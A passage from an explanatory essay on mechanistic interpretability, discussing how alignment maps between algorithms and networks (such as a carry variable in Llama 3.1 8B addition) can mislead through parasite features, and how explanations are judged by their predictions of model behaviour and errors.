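Their second example is harder to dismiss, because researchers had proposed its variable, the carry, as a plausible part of how models add. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one from the ones column, but adding 18 and 11 does not. Copying the carry variable from the second sum to the first should therefore change the first answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

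The model did not seem to need the two dimensions that Sutter and colleagues' map used. It normally solved 99.1% of the additions, and still solved 98.8% after the researchers removed those dimensions. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. They caution that models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop does not prove that the dimensions were unused. But they could also use the difference between sums with and without carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, such as 3, which a real carry variable should not do.

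For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions of representation space where the model produces singular and plural verbs, respectively. For both parasite features, however, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. Interchange accuracy alone did not reveal this difference.

### Judging a map by its predictions

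Neither unrestricted maps nor linear ones are safe, so we need a way to decide which maps to trust. Geiger and colleagues propose considering what an explanation is for. We observe only a small part of a system's behavior and want to predict the rest. We may also want to predict what it will do after further training. We often have only a rough idea of what belongs to a task, so success on a fixed set of examples is not our real goal.

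Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child follows the three-step algorithm and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we would expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, the state we called "the second pair is equal" represented, at best, equality only for faces. A map can support such predictions for a network only if the network itself assigns the right values of the variables to new objects.

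There is some evidence that alignments can help predict whether a model will answer new versions of a task correctly. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped make such predictions. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and a new version might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The model tended to be right when it processed the new input with the same algorithm as before.

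These experiments predicted the model's own answers, including its mistakes, which matters because high interchange accuracy on new inputs would not be enough. A sufficiently powerful map could learn to read the four objects from a random network's state, compare them, and choose a state that leads to the right output. If the map had learned a general rule for equality, it would also work for arrows, but the network without the map would still perform at chance.

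Predicting mistakes can also give us a reason to prefer an algorithm that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with this exception built in would fit perfectly, but under it none of the network's answers would count as errors. With the simpler algorithm, we can say that the network gave the wrong answer because it mistook the two objects for equal. The exception is like the separate rule for "kick the bucket" in Zadrozny's corpus, but here we may have independent grounds for calling it a mistake, for example if the larger system tends to correct it.

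Several explanations may remain possible even when their predictions are good. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that more than one algorithm can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks (2026)* notes that under its definition, every model has a circuit with any chosen number of components, because a trivial causal model qualifies. Sutter and colleagues distinguish this lack of uniqueness from the problem of parasite features, since an alignment could be the only one possible and still be parasitic.

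Several explanations are harmless if they describe the same process in more or less detail. A network that computes L and R and then compares them also implements an algorithm that computes L and does the rest in one step. Both descriptions can be true, and someone interested only in the first pair may prefer the shorter one.

With a suitable map, the circuit that computes the final answer directly passes the same interchange tests as a circuit that compares L with R, but Evans's test of loss tells them apart. If we destroy the part that holds L, the circuit that compares L with R can no longer answer reliably, while the direct circuit answers as well as before because it never used L to work out the answer. A defender of the alignment could correctly object that destroying this part is not an intervention on L under the map. But anyone who relied on the three-step algorithm to predict the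 effects of damage would be wrong about the direct circuit.
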